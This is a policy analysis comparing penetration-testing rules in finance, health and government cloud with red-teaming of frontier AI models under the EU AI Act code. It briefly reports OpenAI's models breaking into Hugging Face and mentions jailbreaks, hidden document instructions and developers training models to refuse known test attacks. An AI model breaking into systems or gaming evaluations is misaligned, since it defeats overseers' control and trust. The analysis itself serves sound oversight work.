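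The provider's duties depend on the class of change. Routine changes, such as ordinary patches, need no notice. An "adaptive" change, such as a larger than usual feature update, requires notice within 10 business days after the work is finished. A "transformative" change, such as moving large amounts of government data to another data centre, requires notice 30 business days before the work starts, again 10 business days before, and twice more afterwards. FedRAMP recommends, but doesn't require, an outside review before a transformative change if the security decisions need human judgement. In an emergency, the provider can make the change first and do the assessment and paperwork later.

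In FedRAMP's examples, adding models to an already approved AI service is an adaptive change, provided that government data doesn't reach any new service. Adding an AI capability that handles the data differently, for instance by training on it, is transformative. These examples suit a programme concerned with where government data goes, but they would be a poor guide to whether a jailbreak test is still valid. A replacement model can be more likely to follow instructions hidden in a document even if the data stays where it was. Under FedRAMP's example, the agency might hear about the replacement two weeks afterwards.

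### Showing that testers are qualified and independent

PCI DSS allows either an employee or an outsider to do the penetration test, as long as they are qualified. GuidePoint Security notes that the standard requires no particular certification, so the company itself has to show that the tester is qualified, usually through the tester's experience and training. Oddly, a company needs an approved vendor for its external scans, which are largely automated, but not for the penetration test, which depends much more on skill.

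The proposed HIPAA rule isn't much stricter. Core Security's *Proposed HIPAA Update Makes Yearly Pen Testing Mandatory* quotes the rule's definition of a qualified person, which requires appropriate knowledge of and experience with accepted cybersecurity principles and methods. Many people who have never done a penetration test would meet that definition.

Organisational independence is a weaker condition than being external. In PCI practice, it means testers don't manage or maintain the systems they attack, so an employee from another department can qualify. NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) also accepts internal auditors for the independent audits it requires from the largest companies, as long as the company's owners, managers and employees don't influence the auditors' decisions. An AI developer could meet either definition of independence with a separate in-house red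 team.

FedRAMP demands much more of assessors. Its recognition rules, published in June (FedRAMP, 2026), require accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA). New entrants should expect to spend at least a year in A2LA's programme first, according to FedRAMP's guidance for applicants. A2LA then checks the firm every year and reassesses it fully every two years. To keep its status, the firm must complete at least two assessments every two years, and work by staff without the required qualifications doesn't count. The firm also can't assess a service within two years of advising the provider on it. This last rule would be relevant to any AI red-teaming firms that help design the safeguards they later attack.

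Accreditation hasn't guaranteed good work. In a consultation paper on its assessor rules, FedRAMP complained that assessors kept submitting packages with inaccurate or incomplete testing, and that some had to resubmit several times. It proposed that each penetration tester have two years' experience and at least one certification from a list of 21. Some of the 21 are for hands-on attackers, but others are for forensic investigators, who work out what happened after a break-in.

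The same paper proposed a practical exam, which is better evidence of skill than most certificates. FedRAMP wanted one because senior and junior assessors already had to pass a technical exercise, while penetration testers did not. Candidates would remotely attack a network of Windows and Linux machines and document the weaknesses they found, so they could pass without any experience of jailbreaking language models.

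### Whether twelve months is the right interval

The rules' requirements set a twelve-month interval without citing any comparison of similar organisations that test at different intervals. Good evidence for the interval would come from comparing how many serious flaws each group leaves open, or how many breaches it suffers. Such a comparison would be hard to do well, because organisations that test often probably take more care over everything else too.

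The differences among these rules suggest that the twelve-month interval is based more on convention than on measurement. NERC chose 15 and 36 months for its assessments, and the FTC accepts monitoring in place of an annual test, while New York no longer does. The stated aim of the PCI requirement is to test as often as new attacks and threats demand, which could be more or less often than once a year. FedRAMP (2022) set a 12-month limit between penetration tests but let officials approve a longer gap if they documented the reason. A yearly interval also fits budgets and annual assessments, which may explain much of its appeal.

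A simple calculation shows when an annual test is useful. Suppose a test result stays valid until the next significant change, and such changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. The average share of the year for which the result is valid is then:

(1 − e^(−λ)) / λ

If a system undergoes one significant change a year, the result of an annual penetration test stays valid for about 63% of the year, or seven and a half months. With six changes, it stays valid for about two months. The calculation leaves out new attacks and any retesting after changes. For a company that updates its systems often, the PCI DSS requirement to retest after significant changes therefore matters more than the annual interval.

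### When tests shrink to fit the rule

A company that has to buy a test every year has a reason to buy the smallest one that satisfies the rule. PCI DSS lets a company define its own testing methodology, and under the Safeguards Rule the company's own risk assessment determines what the annual test covers. This flexibility is sensible because a small lender and a national one face different threats, but a company can also use it to keep its weakest systems out of scope and still meet the requirement.

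There is some evidence that fixed dates encourage companies to focus on passing the audit. FedRAMP listed an end to rushing paperwork just before an audit among the benefits of its second 20x pilot. But under the pilot's more flexible rules, assessors were unsure how deep their testing had to go.

The argument over the HIPAA proposal has become political. TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates* reports that more than 100 hospital systems, provider organisations and industry associations asked HHS to withdraw the proposal because of its cost and timetable. In March 2026 the White House warned in its cyber strategy against reducing cyber defence to "a costly checklist". Paula Stannard, who runs the HHS office responsible for the rule, replied that a successful attack can cost far more than the precautions, but said no decision had been made on what to keep.

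The best argument for a fixed minimum is that it makes neglect easy to see. A regulator can tell whether a company did a test in the past year, but can argue for months about whether its testing was "regular". According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, PCI DSS required companies to check which systems the standard covered, but the check had no pass-or-fail result and many companies neglected it. Version 4.0 made the check a formal requirement, at least every 12 months and after significant changes. HHS makes a similar case in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), saying that existing guidance has not been instructive enough to get companies to comply.

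On balance, a minimum testing frequency seems worth having, but it needs a rule about scope. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance sets one by listing six routes of attack that testers must try, including phishing the provider's administrators and using one customer's account to reach another's data. The provider can leave out a route that doesn't apply, such as a mobile app it doesn't have, but the test plan must say why. A government official must approve any other departure from the list, and the assessor may record the omission as a high-risk finding. A provider that wants a narrower test therefore has to argue for it in writing to someone who doesn't work for it.

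### Applying the rules to models that change several times a year

If PCI's rule on testing after significant changes had applied to OpenAI in 2026, its releases after GPT-5.5 could have required six more tests by the end of November. Three would have fallen in September, so tests as long as the one for GPT-5.6 would have overlapped, and OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to call some of the changes insignificant. FedRAMP's approach, in which the amount of work depends on the type of change, would fit better. A developer would need different categories from FedRAMP's, based on the model's behaviour and safeguards, but the duty to keep its reasoning on file for an outsider to inspect could stay.

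PCI DSS also requires the test after the change, so under a similar rule customers could be using a new model for weeks before anyone outside had attacked it. NERC's rule for new equipment is a better precedent because it requires the assessment before the equipment goes live. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance also requires the first penetration test to be at most six months old when the assessor submits its report. An age limit for AI tests would have to apply to each version separately. If it applied to the developer as a whole, a six-month limit would have let the April tests of GPT-5.5 support the release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

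The same guidance requires testers to attack the production system for some of the routes, because development and test environments are rarely identical to it. UK AISI couldn't verify the final set-up of GPT-5.5, which is a good reason to copy that requirement. The guidance also sets testers' access. Providers must let the test phishing emails past their filters, so that the result measures how staff respond, and testers bypass firewalls that would otherwise block them. An AI rule could likewise require one round of attacks on the model alone and another with every safeguard running.

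Other parts would transfer badly. Under the 2022 guidance, a service built on an approved cloud platform generally doesn't have to retest the platform. That works when the service and the platform are separate enough, but Bing chat and its underlying model were not. The FTC's exception for continuous monitoring is also a bad fit. Monitoring can detect when someone changes a server's settings, but the jailbreaks that matter most are the ones a developer's classifiers don't recognise and so can't count.

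An annual test would still be useful for older models that stay on sale unchanged, because no change trigger would apply to them. The FTC's trigger for circumstances that a company has reason to know about would also help, since it could cover a published jailbreak of a similar model.

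## Attack simulations at banks and the certification of security testers

European banks must run ordinary security tests every year. At least once every three years, the largest must also let a team of testers attack their live systems for about three months, without telling the staff who defend those systems. Both requirements come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Regulators call the longer test a threat-led penetration test because the testers imitate attackers who might target the firm.

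The rules for these attacks specify how long a test lasts, how much experience the testers need and what the firm must do with the results.

### Ordinary tests every year, a simulated attack every three

Article 24 of the EU's DORA requires firms to test every system that supports a critical or important function at least once a year. Only the very smallest firms are exempt. The testers must be independent but can be employees. The firm must then rank and fix the problems they find, and check that the fixes worked.

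To meet this annual duty, a firm must choose "appropriate" tests from the list in Article 25, which runs from penetration tests and source code reviews to questionnaires. The firm can probably meet the requirement for some systems without anyone attacking them, whereas PCI DSS requires a penetration test.

FMA's *DORA*, from Austria's financial regulator, lists larger changes, upgrades and incidents as reasons to test, as well as testing on a schedule. Article 25 is stricter for central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns which securities, and for central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers so that a trade still goes through if one side fails. They must do a vulnerability assessment before they deploy or redeploy an application. Like NERC's rule for new equipment, this makes the release the trigger for the test.

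Article 26 requires designated firms to do the threat-led test at least every three years, though the supervising authority can ask for a longer or shorter interval to suit a firm's risks and circumstances. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which fills in the details, lists the firms that authorities should normally designate, including systemically important banks, central counterparties, the biggest trading venues and insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can excuse a listed firm if its importance or risks don't justify the test, and can add unlisted firms.

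Article 26 also allows a supplier shared by several banks, such as a cloud company, to hire an external tester itself for one pooled test that counts for all the banks taking part. This applies when testing the supplier could harm its other customers. Companies that build products on the same frontier model are in a similar position, and few of them could afford to mount a serious attack on it by themselves.

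### One test from notice to attestation

The European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, its framework for these attacks, in 2018, before DORA became law, and the EU wrote DORA's detailed rules to match it. The current version is the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which serves as a handbook. The legal duties are in DORA and the delegated regulation.

A test starts when the authority notifies the firm. The firm appoints a small control team, which runs the test and keeps it secret from the defenders (the blue team). The authority assigns a test manager to follow the work. The firm has three months to submit a project plan and six months to submit a scope document, which its management body must approve. That document lists all the firm's critical or important functions and explains why each is in or out of the test. It also names preliminary "flags" for the systems in scope. These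 flags are the targets the attackers will try to reach. The authority must approve the scope before the test can continue.

An outside threat intelligence provider then studies the firm as an attacker would. Its analysts look for vulnerable software, leaked passwords and revealing posts by employees, and work out which criminal or state-backed groups are likely to target it. This takes about four weeks. The head of the control team chooses at least three attack scenarios from the results. Together, they must cover a service outage, corrupted data and a leak of confidential information. At most one can be based on a speculative future threat instead of on intelligence.

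After the control team and the authority approve the attack plan, the testers attack live systems for at least 12 weeks. They gather information, break in, move from one system to another and try to reach the flags. They report to the control team and the test manager at least weekly. The risks include crashes and lost data, so the control team can suspend the test. Afterwards, the testers must remove any backdoors they installed and securely delete the passwords they collected.

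Testers who get stuck can receive what the regulation calls a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network. The ECB's reasoning is that real attackers have more time and don't have to respect legal or ethical limits, which is much the same as the case for giving AI testers inside information. The testers' final report must list every leg-up, so readers can tell which results depended on help.

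If an employee notices the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing the test. If that isn't possible, then as a last resort the attackers and defenders can continue the test together, and this time still counts towards the 12 weeks.

The control team tells the defenders about the test only once the attack is over. The testers have four weeks to write their report, which must cover their successes, the flags they missed and the methods that failed. The defenders write their own report, matching what they detected to each step of the attack. The two sides replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end. They also do a joint exercise on weaknesses the test exposed and, where relevant, on anything the testers couldn't try.

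After the authority checks both reports, the firm has eight weeks to send it a summary and a remediation plan. For each finding, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed fix and its expected completion date, the staff responsible, and the risk of not fixing the problem.

Finally, the authority issues an attestation confirming that the test followed the rules. It lists the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and whether the firm used internal testers. It doesn't certify that the firm is secure. The ECB's framework has no pass mark, but the authority can withhold the attestation. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, warns that a bank may lose its attestation if secrecy is breached. A bank's voluntary test doesn't count towards the three-year requirement.

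Having no pass mark removes one reason to hire weak testers. This approach suits banks because a supervisor reads the results and can press for repairs while the bank stays open. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge whether the result is good enough, and this kind of attestation wouldn't help with that.

### The people allowed to attack a bank

Article 27 of DORA, in the EUR-Lex text, sets five conditions for testers:

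- They must be of the "highest suitability and reputability".
- They must have the technical and organisational capability for the work, and specific expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red-teaming.
- An accreditation body in an EU country must have certified them, or they must follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework.
- They must provide an independent assurance or an audit report showing that they manage the risks of the test soundly, including the protection of the firm's confidential information.
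- They must have professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

The first condition is too vague to check. The third makes certification optional, because a code of conduct will do instead. The European Commission's delegated regulation is more concrete. Outside providers must hand over detailed CVs and copies of certificates that are appropriate by "recognised market standards", though the regulation doesn't name any certificates. It also sets these minimums:

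| Requirement | Threat intelligence provider | External testers |
|---|---|---|
| References from earlier assignments | 3 | 5 |
| Manager's experience | 5 years in threat intelligence | 5 years in penetration testing and red-teaming |
| Rest of the team | 1 person with 2 years' experience | 2 people with 2 years' experience each |
| Earlier assignments, counted across the team | 3 | 5 |
| Separation of roles | No defensive work for the firm at the same time; separate from the testers | No work for a threat intelligence provider that is also defending the firm; separate from the intelligence staff |

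In exceptional circumstances, a firm can hire a team that doesn't meet these requirements, as long as the firm takes measures to reduce the extra risk and records them. The authority can still block the contract.

Years of experience are easy to check but are a weak measure of skill, since somebody can do mediocre work for five years. References should help, although a provider will choose its happiest clients. The figures also only make sense in a mature profession. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, so a rule requiring five years of experience in jailbreaking chatbots would exclude nearly everybody. A standard for AI testers would have to count assignments instead, or grant the exception routinely.

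Firms can use their own staff for a threat-led test, but only with the authority's approval. The authority must verify that the firm has devoted enough resources to the test and avoided conflicts of interest. The internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm, or for an IT company in its group, for the previous 12 months. The threat intelligence must still come from outside the firm.

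A firm that uses internal testers must hire an external team for every third test. The Commission counts a mixed team as internal, so adding one outside consultant doesn't satisfy the rule. A firm that tests every three years could therefore go nine years between fully external tests. Large banks under direct ECB supervision must use external testers every time.

External testers may not be independent. A company that sold the bank its security systems, for example, would be attacking its own work. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) bars providers whose past or current services create a conflict of interest, and strongly recommends hiring a different provider for each test. A new team brings different habits and methods. It also has less to gain from pleasing the bank if the bank will hire someone else for the next test, though the ECB doesn't make this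 argument.

### The Bank of England's version

The UK has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. It has the same basic parts: threat intelligence from one accredited provider, an attack on live systems, and a remediation plan that the regulator follows up. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, a test takes 9 to 12 months on average, including about 14 weeks for the attack phase.

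The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* lists three occasions for a CBEST test: the regulator requests one as part of normal supervision, a firm asks for one, or the regulator calls for one after an incident. The criteria include no fixed interval, which gives the regulator more freedom than a three-year rule would and lets it concentrate on the firms that worry it most. But an outsider can't tell when a particular bank is overdue, and a regulator short of staff could let the gaps between tests grow without breaking any rule.

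The UK is stricter than the EU about who does the testing. Under DORA, a bank has to show that its chosen testers meet the requirements, whereas CBEST requires it to choose from a register of accredited companies. These companies must also belong to CREST, a membership body for security firms, and employ people who have passed particular CREST exams. The register saves banks from repeating the same checks, but it also limits the supply of testers. The Bank of England lists provider availability among the factors that determine how long a test takes.

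A bank must tell CREST if a provider tries to manipulate the process, and a provider must tell the regulator if it suspects that the bank has kept vulnerable systems out of scope, warned its defenders or pressed for a favourable report. AI testers could also more easily resist pressure from developers if they had somewhere to report it.

The regulators' 2025 analysis of CBEST tests found that firms often failed to maintain strong configuration practices, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* counted 469 successful tactics across 13 tests, or about 36 per test. He thought the tests were limited because each one captures a single point in time, and he argued for continuous automated testing alongside them. The count reflects the skill of the attackers more than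 the value of CBEST. To judge the scheme, one would want to know whether the same banks did better in their next test.

### What a certificate shows

The security industry certifies both companies and individuals, and the two kinds of certification are easy to confuse. CREST accredits companies, holds them to a code of conduct and handles complaints about them. It also examines individual testers.

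Two CREST exams matter for CBEST. The Bank of England describes the Certified Simulated Attack Manager exam as covering penetration testing, project management and the control of risks to working systems. The Certified Simulated Attack Specialist exam is meant to show that someone is very experienced in the attack techniques. Certified people must sign off all the provider's major activities and reports, but they don't have to do all the work, so the client should ask who else is on the team. CREST's certificates have generally lasted three years, after which the holder has to qualify again.

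CHECK is the British government's scheme for testing its own systems and those of critical national infrastructure. The National Cyber Security Centre runs it, approves companies and requires a qualified team leader on each job. The centre has traditionally qualified leaders separately for infrastructure and for web applications. This is a useful precedent for AI testing, which also needs several distinct skills.

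The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) is a certificate for individuals who pass a practical exam. Candidates have just under 24 hours to break into a set of machines on a private network, and another 24 to write a report. The original certificate never expires, so two people who list it on their CVs may have passed the exam ten years apart. In November 2024 OffSec, the company that issues it, added a version called OSCP+, which lapses after three years unless the holder renews it.

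CREST accepts that an OSCP holder has proved they can do penetration testing, but argues that one person's certificate doesn't show that a company can run a threat-led test. In a white paper, CREST (2025) also warns of the risks of hiring unaccredited testers. CREST has an interest in this argument because it sells accreditation, but it is right that an exam can't show whether an employer has insurance or stores stolen passwords safely. However, FedRAMP's complaints about its own accredited assessors are a reason to doubt that accredited companies find more flaws. Even CREST (2026) accepts other credentials in its advice to buyers, which tells them to look for staff with its certificates "or equivalent" and to request evidence of the provider's methods and retesting.

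The ECB has become less attached to particular certificates. Its procurement guidelines in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2018) had an annex listing qualifications and certifications. The 2025 guidance deliberately recommends none, because certificates keep appearing and disappearing. The ECB instead tells banks how to judge whichever ones a tester has:

- Did the candidate do technical tasks in a lab, or only answer multiple-choice questions?
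- Did anyone supervise the exam? Without supervision, a colleague could have helped, and the answers to some exams are easy to find online.
- Does the certificate last for life, or does the holder have to retake the exam or keep training?
- Were the requirements the same when this person passed?
- Did candidates need any education or experience before they could enter?

Even after these checks, the ECB tells banks not to rely on certificates alone and to talk to the testers to find out what they know. This advice is sensible, but it is based on how exams work, not on a comparison of how certified and uncertified testers perform. The Bank of England trusts CREST's exams for a similar reason. Its regulators assessed the exams and judged that they demonstrate skill, knowledge and competence.

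To test whether certificates predict performance, researchers could give certified and uncertified testers with similar experience the same system, containing flaws the researchers already know about, and count how many each group finds. Comparing the two groups' results at work would be misleading, because people who take hard exams were probably better or keener to begin with, and certified testers may get different clients.

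Without such a comparison, it seems reasonable to trust a practical exam for roughly what it covers. Somebody who has broken into a network of unfamiliar machines in a day can probably do it again. The exam is weaker evidence that the same person can stay hidden inside a bank's network for 12 weeks.

### Why three years suits a bank

The tests are expensive and take up many people's time, so the ECB doesn't expect firms to do them often, and the norm is once every three years. The ECB doesn't claim to have found that this is the safest interval.

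An annual test would be impractical because a firm that used all the time available under this timetable would need more than 14 months, not counting the time the authority needs to review documents. The firm would spend six months on preparation, about four weeks on threat intelligence and two or three weeks on the attack plan. The attack would take at least 12 weeks, the reports and replay up to ten, and the summary and remediation plan up to eight more. The next annual test would therefore begin before the firm had finished planning its repairs from the last one. Attacks at long and somewhat uncertain intervals are also easier to keep secret, since defenders who knew when to expect one would be on their guard.

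A three-year interval makes sense only if the target changes slowly, as banks do in some ways. A bank that settles payments this year will still do so in three years, often on much the same systems, and habits such as careless configuration can last for years. The threat-led test also examines how well staff detect and respond to an intruder, which doesn't change with every software update. The yearly tests are meant to cover new applications in the meantime.

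The earlier formula for how long a test result stays valid can be stretched to an interval of T years, with significant changes still arriving at random at an average rate of λ a year. The average share of the interval for which the result is valid becomes:

(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

With T = 3 and one significant change every five years, the result is valid for about 75% of the interval. With one change a year, this falls to 32%, or just under one of the three years. So even for a bank, a three-year interval is adequate only if most changes leave the main findings intact.

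The interval also makes sense only if attackers don't change too quickly, because the intelligence behind the scenarios will be nearly three years old before anyone replaces it. That looks less likely than it did when the ECB published its framework in 2018. No intelligence provider would have put anything like Cathedral's AI agents in a scenario three years earlier. DORA lets authorities shorten the interval, and this seems a good reason to do it.

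A frontier developer's offices, staff accounts and the systems that store model weights change slowly enough to be a reasonable subject for a threat-led test, though a company that is growing quickly and attracts capable attackers should probably have one more often than a bank. The models change far too fast for this kind of test. A 12-week attack on GPT-5.6 that began on launch day would have ended on 1 October, four weeks after OpenAI released the first GPT-6 model.

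## What the EU code of practice requires

EU law is much less specific about testing frontier AI than about testing banks. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most advanced general-purpose models, including by adversarial testing. They must also report serious incidents, protect the models against cyber threats, and assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers that come with such models' capabilities. The article sets no testing interval and no qualifications for testers. Those details are in a code of practice that developers can choose to sign.

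Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, deals with systemic risks. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had not signed by late July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

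A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and prove it some other way. Signing makes compliance easier to prove, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission's AI Office can now demand information, ask for access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says its first choice is informal "technical compliance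 dialogues", with these powers in reserve.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and reports that one set of questions covered independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission was still reviewing replies in October, according to the news site Arab48, which noted that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the rules.

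The AI Office has few people for this work. Soares reports 38 staff in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. The code leaves many technical judgements to developers. A small team can check whether a report arrived on time, but it will struggle to second-guess many of those judgements.

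### When a developer has to test

Each signatory writes a framework, its own policy for assessing and reducing systemic risks. For each new model, the signatory also sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The rules on when to test are spread over several parts of the chapter.

| Occasion | What the developer must do | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
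| Trigger points that the developer chooses | Lighter evaluations, which can be automated | Not required |
| Before a model goes on the market | Full risk assessment and Model Report | Required, unless an exemption applies |
| Something materially undermines the case for release | New full assessment and updated report | Required, unless an exemption applies or earlier work is still appropriate |
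| Every six months, for the most capable models on the market | New full assessment and updated report, with exceptions | Required, unless an exemption applies or earlier work is still appropriate |
| Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework | Review of the framework | Not required |

Developers run the lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's development and use. They can base these points on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computing power it uses to answer, or what tools it has. A developer might, for example, run automated tests each time training compute doubles, and again before its own staff start using the model. The chapter sets no trigger points itself, but the framework must describe and justify the ones the developer chooses. If the results are worrying, the developer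 must investigate further or move to a full assessment.

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. Measure 7.6 has two rules for when the developer must repeat the process for a model already on the market, one based on events and the other on the calendar.

The event rule applies when a developer has reasonable grounds to believe its case for release no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, and advances that cast doubt on the original tests. A serious incident or near miss also counts, even if it involved a similar model from another company. Other developers of similar agents may therefore have had reason to revisit their own reports when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

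If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the model. This is stricter than PCI DSS, which lets a company test after the change. For events outside the developer's control, the deadline is only "a reasonable amount of time". The examples don't mention a change to the safeguards alone. Such a change should still count if the case for release depends on the safeguards, as it probably does for any model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

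Under the calendar rule, a developer must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for every risk.

Suppose a developer releases its best model in February and gives it a web browser in April. If the browser materially changes the risks, the developer must complete a new assessment before releasing the browser, and the next calendar update is due in October. If the developer doesn't change the model after February, no update is due in August, even though attackers have had six months to learn how to break it. Only the event rule could then require another assessment, and the developer decides whether its conditions are met.

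The six-month rule may rarely matter for a company that releases models as often as OpenAI. None of its flagships from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra went six months without a successor, so the assessment before each release matters much more.

When a developer repeats a model's assessment, it can keep any part of the earlier one that is "still appropriate". This avoids unnecessary work, but it may also let the developer reuse an old outside evaluation for an updated version of the model without claiming an exemption.

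In the 12-month review, the developer checks whether its framework suits its current models and those it expects over the next year, and records any occasions when it failed to follow the framework. The review is closer to a compliance self-audit than to an annual test, and it does not require any red-teaming.

### Who belongs on the team, and how long they get

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing. It gives three kinds of qualification as a guide:

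- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from study or from work in a field with transferable knowledge

The allowance for new fields avoids the problem that DORA's five-year minimum would cause in AI testing. But the list favours research experience over skill at breaking models. A virologist with a doctorate would meet the guide without ever having attempted a jailbreak, while a regular winner of jailbreaking contests would have to argue that this was equivalent engineering experience. None of the three requires a practical exam like those network testers take. The guide makes most sense for a team that includes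 both kinds of people, which the appendix calls for.

The same appendix requires adequate access, information, staff, computing power and time. Access can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with few or no safeguards. The appendix lists "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate amount of time for most risks and methods.

The 20 business days, or four weeks, have to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging and running them, and analysing the results, so a team may spend only part of the period attacking the model. The figure is an example rather than a minimum, so a developer could allow ten days and argue that a particular test needed no more. The chapter gives no evidence for choosing 20 days over 10 or 40. Twenty is at least realistic, since the private firms that attacked GPT-5.6 had more than a month.

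### Who counts as a qualified outside evaluator

Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators, as well as the developer's own team, to evaluate each systemic risk unless an exemption applies. The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. One organisation is unlikely to be expert in all four, so a developer may need several.

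To be adequately qualified, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models. It must have suitable information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. It must also be independent, which the glossary defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching its conclusions free from the developer's control.

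The chapter doesn't say how much of its income an evaluator can earn from one developer and still meet that definition. A security firm that earns 5% is probably independent under any sensible reading, and one that earns 80% probably isn't. To make the test more definite, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports that participants suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial independence. The AI Office describes its position as provisional.

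The system is meant for evaluators that developers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for that workshop excluded the experts the Commission can appoint for its own model evaluations.

Outside evaluators must get the kinds of resources that Appendix 3.4 describes. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without permission. Otherwise, it could train the next model to refuse exactly those attacks and appear to have solved the problem.

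The text is less clear about whether outsiders must attack the safeguards. Appendix 3.3 requires that safeguards be tested under attack, and more thoroughly the more the release decision depends on them. But red-teaming is only one of many evaluation methods in the chapter, and nothing expressly prevents a developer from having its own staff run the jailbreak tests while outsiders measure capabilities. Readers of a Model Report should therefore check what the outside evaluators did.

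### Skipping the outside test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

A developer doesn't need an outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a model could need an outside test for cyber risk but not for biological risk.

OpenAI's August update to GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this could work, whether or not OpenAI relied on the exemption. The July version could serve as the reference if OpenAI had completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and given the AI Office its Model Report. There must also be no other good reason to think the July version's risks unacceptable. OpenAI would then have to meet three conditions for a risk such as cyber misuse:

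- It foresees no materially different way for the new version to cause harm.
- The new version scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, ignoring negligible error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- OpenAI knows of no difference, including in the safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

OpenAI's unchanged risk rating supports the exemption, but the classifiers it tunes for each model make the exemption harder to justify. Retuning them is a known difference, but it would rule out the exemption only if OpenAI could reasonably foresee a material increase in risk. Capability benchmarks would be little help in judging that. Somebody would have to attack the new classifiers, and the exemption removes the requirement for an outsider to do it.

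Repeated use of the exemption could make this worse. The definition of a reference model doesn't expressly require that the model was ever tested externally, so a developer could apparently compare each version with the one before. If it ignored a one-percentage-point rise each time, the fifth update could score five points above the last externally tested version. Comparing every update with that version instead would close this loophole.

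Models released before the code was published in July 2025 can also serve as references without having gone through the new assessment. This helps providers of small, cheap models that are plainly weaker than one already on the market, but a new flagship would fail the benchmark condition.

### Skipping it because nobody suitable is available

The other exemption applies if a developer looks early for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The chapter gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days.

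Suppose a developer opens a call for biological evaluators eight weeks before a planned launch. The call takes four weeks. Two organisations apply, but one can't securely handle weapons-related material and the other is busy for three months. The developer can then launch on schedule without an outside biological test, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable and justify the omission in its Model Report. The chapter doesn't specify how large the allowance should be or require the developer to wait for the busy evaluator.

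The AI Office would have good reason to ask whether eight weeks before the launch was early enough. Even a successful call would have left only four weeks, and a 20-day evaluation would have used all of them, leaving no time to sign contracts or fix any problems. If the developer had started six months before the launch, it could have waited for the busy evaluator and still had a few weeks to spare.

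Without this exemption, a real shortage of qualified evaluators could block a release through no fault of the developer. But a developer could also deter evaluators by offering low fees or an impossible timetable. The AI Office invited 20 organisations to its July workshop, partly because of their experience with such evaluations, so a developer that claims to have found nobody should have to show whom it asked and on what terms.

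### Testing after release

Measure 3.5 requires developers to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement doesn't depend on a release date, and it doesn't apply to any risk for which the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Developers must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants.

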